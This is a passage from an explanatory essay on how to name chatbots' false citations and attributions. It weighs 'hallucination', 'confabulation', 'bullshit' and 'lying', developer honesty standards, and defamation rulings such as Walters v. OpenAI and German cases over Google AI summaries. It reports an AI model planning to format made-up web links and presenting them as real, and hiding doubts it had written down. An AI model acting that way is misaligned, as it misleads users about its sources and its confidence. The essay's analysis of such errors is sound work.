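| Lie | It represented the attribution as false, or at least not as true | Only with evidence of what it represented when it wrote the sentence |
| Hallucination | It perceived something that was not there | Never literally, though the industry uses the word for any false output |
| Confabulation | It filled a gap in its memory without any awareness of doing so | If it never learned the link to K and had no sign that the link was missing |
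| Bullshit | It was indifferent to whether J published the finding | If it would have named J whatever it represented about the source |
| Error, or false attribution | Nothing | Always |

### Hallucination and confabulation

In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, give three reasons why the term is a bad description of a chatbot's mistakes. First, researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, so the comparison relies on an unclear concept. Second, there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious perceptual experiences. Third, hallucinating is a fault in perception, whereas producing a sentence is a kind of action. A chatbot that answers from memory and names J instead of K has not misperceived anything.

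"Hallucination" is arguably now a technical term that no longer refers to perception. OpenAI's report on o1-preview uses the phrase "intentional hallucinations", which makes sense only if the word has lost its medical meaning. But the technical term covers a wrong birthday, a misremembered journal and a link that a model planned to make up, so it gives a reader very little information. Pantsar and Fabry also suspect a commercial reason for its popularity, since "hallucination" may sound better to customers than "mistake".

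Benj Edwards, a journalist at *Ars Technica*, proposed "confabulation" in 2023. A person confabulates when she fills a gap in her memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive. This is closer to the J and K example, where the model has learned the finding but lacks the link to its source. Pantsar and Fabry reject this word too. They point out that it has several meanings in psychology, and that the one concerned with memory applies to events in a person's own past, while a chatbot has no such past. That seems a little strict for citations, because people who forget where they read a fact also fill the gap with a plausible newspaper.

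A more practical problem is that "confabulation" assumes the model was unaware that it was making something up. That assumption needs evidence, just as an accusation of lying does. If o1-preview represented the links it gave for brownie recipes as made up, "confabulation" would be the wrong word.

### The argument that it is bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, defended a third word, "bullshit", in their paper *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They take it from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. One of their examples is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

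Frankfurt sometimes described bullshit only as indifference to truth, and sometimes added that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues treat these as two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech made with indifference to its truth but no intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. Hard bullshit adds that intention. The student is a hard bullshitter if he wants the examiner to think he is reporting what he learned.

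They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions:

1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
2. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its design is to produce convincing, humanlike text rather than true text.
3. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its statements are true.

One objection to calling ChatGPT a bullshitter is that a rock also lacks intentions, and nobody would call a rock a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like attempts to state facts.

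Their argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. Developers shape a chatbot by keeping the changes that produce the outputs they want, and some philosophers think such selection can give a system goals. ChatGPT's goal would then be to seem like a normal conversational partner. If so, it misleads people about what kind of thing they are talking to, even when everything it says about the world is correct.

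The three philosophers say in Live Science's *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating'* that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it gets things right. On their view, crediting the finding to K would be bullshit as much as crediting it to J. The word therefore describes how the model produces citations in general and doesn't distinguish the false ones from the true ones. This makes it somewhat useful as a warning, because it gives readers a reason to check citations that look fine.

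### Whether training for accuracy is a concern for truth

The second step of the argument relies on an incomplete description of training. Pantsar and Fabry say that the training after pretraining aims for answers that are well-formed, factually correct, and free of harmful content. If developers select for factual correctness, they are not designing models only to sound convincing.

Hicks and colleagues' own case for hard bullshit depends on the claim that selecting for humanlike text can give a model the goal of seeming human, so they can't easily deny that selecting for accurate answers could give it the goal of being accurate. They could answer that training selects for what graders believe is accurate. Since graders probably miss false citations more often than other errors, a model could have something like a concern for truth about capital cities but very little concern for truth about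 citations.

Indifference is also easy to confuse with ignorance. A model that has learned no link between J and the finding is equally likely to credit J whether or not J published it, but a sincere, ignorant speaker would do no better. An indifferent speaker, by contrast, ignores information she has. To show that a model is indifferent, researchers would have to find a signal that the model lacks the source, then show that it names a source just as often with the signal as without it.

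The evidence on whether models are indifferent to truth is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default when it did not recognize a name, so its answers depended on an internal signal of what information it had. Models that abstain on most of the questions they can't answer are hard to describe as indifferent to truth. But o1-preview wrote down doubts about a word puzzle and then gave an answer that expressed none, which is much closer to the indifference Frankfurt described.

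Pantsar and Fabry object to the term "bullshit". They argue that even soft bullshit implies a speaker with an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. This is not entirely convincing, since something without an agenda also has no intention to mislead people about it. Their criticism is more convincing for hard bullshit, which requires actual intentions. Hicks and colleagues show only that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions. Part of their argument also concerns what the developers intended, which is separate from what the chatbot does.

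### Doing without mental metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry think it is a mistake to search for a better metaphor. A metaphor helps when it maps something familiar onto something unfamiliar, as "I'm a little rusty today" uses machines to describe a mind. It fails if the two things are too different, if nobody can say which parts correspond, or if the familiar thing is unclear. They conclude that hallucination, confabulation and bullshit all fail in at least one of these ways.

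Some writers propose calling false output "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong", and suggest discussing ChatGPT simply as a computer program. They worry that some readers take metaphors about chatbots literally and come to think that a chatbot perceives or feels things. These readers may then trust its advice on emotionally sensitive matters as though it came from a person.

This is good advice for most false attributions. "The chatbot credited J with a finding that J did not publish" is short and doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. It is also more informative than "hallucination" because it shows which part of the attribution is wrong.

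But plain words can also leave out something important. Calling o1-preview's brownie links "inaccurate" omits the reasoning behind them, which is the most worrying part. Pantsar and Fabry wrote their preprint in September 2024, when reasoning models were only just appearing, and had no transcripts of such reasoning to consider. If models have functional beliefs, that also weakens the claim that all mental words are metaphors here, because saying a model "represented the source as nonexistent" would then be a literal claim that researchers can test.

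### Telling people that ChatGPT will lie

Simon Willison, a software developer, took the opposite view in April 2023. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, he agrees that language models have no intentions or opinions and that people shouldn't treat them as human. But he would first deal with people trusting ChatGPT's facts too much, because he thinks this does more direct harm than thinking of it as a person. He thinks the second problem will be easier to explain once people know about the errors.

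He compares two messages. One is that ChatGPT will lie to you. The other is that it doesn't lie, because lying implies intent, but hallucinates, or rather confabulates, and that even this term is too human. A new user will remember the first message but probably won't finish reading the second. People have learned from science fiction to expect computers that are never wrong, so the warning has to be strong enough to overcome that expectation.

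Willison is right that a warning has to be short, but he offers no evidence that "lie" works better than other short words. The word could also mislead people about how to protect themselves. A liar knows the truth, so a user who thinks the chatbot is lying might press it until it confesses and then trust its next answer. Users may also look for a motive, and ChatGPT had no obvious reason to mislead Davis about tweets. "ChatGPT makes things up, including its sources" is nearly as short and makes clear what to check. Willison himself uses the phrase "they make things up".

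*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, gives some idea of what users regard as deception. It reports a survey of 220 people about ChatGPT and interviews with 12 of them. "Banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, occurs when a technology gives people false or misleading information in a setting where their mental habits lead them to accept it. The machine need not intend to deceive.

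The participants most often reported oversimplified answers (53.64%, or 118 people) and outdated information (42.27%, or 93 people). They met such answers most often in research. People would not normally call an outdated answer a lie, so if these reports are typical, a warning about lying would leave out much of what users find misleading.

However, these figures don't measure how common invented sources are. Zhan and colleagues gave participants a fixed set of categories, none of them specifically about sources: oversimplification, outdated information, factual inaccuracies, misleading implications and fabricated stories. Participants could also report only what they noticed, and an oversimplified answer is much easier to notice than a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Describing the categories as deceptive may have influenced the answers too.

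The study supports Willison on one point. People became more cautious after they encountered deceptive information, so learning about the errors seems to change how they use ChatGPT. But some came to trust it more once they saw its advantages, and the study didn't compare different warnings. Researchers could settle the matter by showing each group of people a different warning and counting how many in each group check a false citation.

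### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own published standards use the language of honesty freely. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Under it, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and avoid expressing more confidence than it has. It also rules out trying to create false impressions, including through technically true statements. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so a story with invented footnotes doesn't break them.

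OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells models not to mislead users by deliberately making untrue statements or withholding important information, and to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond what they know. It also ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer.

A model can breach these standards by inventing a source even if it doesn't know the attribution is false. Suppose it has no view on whether J published the finding and names J anyway, without any warning. It has asserted something it doesn't believe, which breaches Anthropic's rule about sincere assertion. It has also hidden its uncertainty, which breaches both companies' standards.

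A model that mistakenly represents J as the true source has fallen short on accuracy, which both companies also want, but hasn't breached the honesty rules. If it represents the source as made up and still presents it as real, it breaches the rules on both lying and uncertainty.

The standards are therefore stricter than the traditional definition of lying, and closer to Shiffrin's. They are also hard for outsiders to apply, because they depend on what the model believes. Developers could add a rule that anyone can check by reading the answer, for example that a model answering without retrieval must label every reference as recalled from memory and unverified.

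### Walters v. OpenAI

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for false attributions before philosophers have agreed on what to call the behaviour. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation, and described him as its treasurer. Walters had never held that position, and the complaint contained no such accusation. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

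The circumstances were unusually favourable to OpenAI. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and produced the accusation only after further requests. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

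In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover any damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

The ruling on fault is the most relevant to what a model knows. American defamation law uses two main standards of fault. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. "Actual malice", which public figures such as Walters must prove, means publishing a statement knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is true.

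Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, and he had none. On actual malice, the court relied on unchallenged testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors.

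AEI, a US think tank, quotes the court as finding no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. The ruling on fault concerned what people at the company knew, so the court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT internally represented the accusation as false. If future evidence showed that a model had internally represented an accusation as made up, courts would still have to decide whether that counts as knowledge on the company's part.

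Goldman, who writes about internet law, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. He notes that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. He adds that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim might also fail in England, possibly for different reasons. English law requires serious harm to a person's reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader didn't believe the statement. She also doubts that courts can keep assuming readers discount what a chatbot tells them, since people increasingly rely on chatbots at work.

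### Rulings since Walters

Later cases have involved answers that many people could see. Google's AI Overviews tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The summaries had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that a Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop making the claims.

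Google argued that users could check the linked pages themselves. The court rejected this defence. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, it reasoned that the summaries would be pointless if people had to check everything in them. The Georgia court took nearly the opposite approach, and the warnings helped OpenAI. But Riehl knew that ChatGPT was unreliable and checked its answer, whereas a search engine's summary reaches many people who won't check it.

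In September 2026 a court in Aachen ruled on an AI answer that combined true facts into a false account. When people searched for why a senior doctor had left his post, Google's AI Mode gave a criminal allegation and described court proceedings. The proceedings were real, but they concerned another former professor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that the doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation in August and that Google had declined to act. The court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation.

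The law in Germany is still uncertain. Google and the Munich publishers settled before a higher court could rule, and Google can still challenge the Aachen order. A Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a new form of search result rather than as Google's own speech, but that case was a trademark dispute, and the summary had accurately repeated what other websites said.

American courts have mostly dealt with preliminary questions. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes, describes a claim by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Google's AI summary had falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. The review found no ruling on the substance of the claim by mid-November.

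In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to continue his case against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things, and that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he based the claim of deliberate bias on the chatbot's own output. The judge thought it too early to rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming, and has not decided whether any of Starbuck's claims are true.

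Calvert (2026) calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The evidence on false attributions gives good reason to doubt the theory. A chatbot's account of Google's motives is generated text, like ChatGPT's apology to Davis, and it could falsely attribute motives to the company.

Telling a company about a falsehood is a more reliable way to show what it knew. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that a company could be liable even under the strictest fault standard if someone alerts it to a specific falsehood its software keeps repeating and the company doesn't act promptly. He also thinks that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post, doesn't cover words that a company's own software generates.

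Such notice makes the question of lying much less urgent. Once the doctor in Aachen had written to Google, the company had what it needed to investigate the answer, whatever the model represented. The same applies to anyone who publishes a chatbot's output. Riehl checked the accusation and did not publish it, while Rosenbaum's book came out with false quotations in it. Participants in the study by Zhan and colleagues held developers and hosting platforms responsible for deceptive answers, and users less so.

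### Wording that matches the evidence

Reporters, researchers and publishers can describe a false attribution accurately without settling on a theory of the model. A news report about Davis's case could read:

> ChatGPT cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A search of the literature and the association's press releases found no such study, and an editor at *Science* who covers the field did not know of one.

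This doesn't state that the study never existed, because a search can't prove that. It also leaves out ChatGPT's apology, which readers might take as a confession. If the reporter has seen the model's reasoning, as in the brownie case, the report can describe it:

Before listing the links, the model wrote that it could not retrieve real web addresses and should format plausible ones. Its answer did not mention this.

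Readers can then judge for themselves how close this comes to lying.

An evaluation should report errors separately from any evidence of dishonesty. With the invented numbers from the worked example, it could read:

Of 200 attributions, 60 were false. Of these, 25 named a source that does not exist, and 35 named a real source that does not contain the claim. When asked separately, the model rejected 15 of the 60 false attributions, but also 14 of the 140 correct ones. We did not examine its reasoning or internal activity, so we cannot tell whether it represented any of the false attributions as false when it wrote them.

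A correction has to put the record right and identify what was wrong with the attribution. For the Broussard quotation in Rosenbaum's book, it could read:

> We credited these words to Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence*. They do not appear there. She said them in a 2023 interview with "Marketplace Tech". The author used AI tools while preparing the book, but we have not established whether they caused the error. We are responsible for printing it.

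The last sentence holds whether a chatbot or a person put the wrong title next to the quotation.
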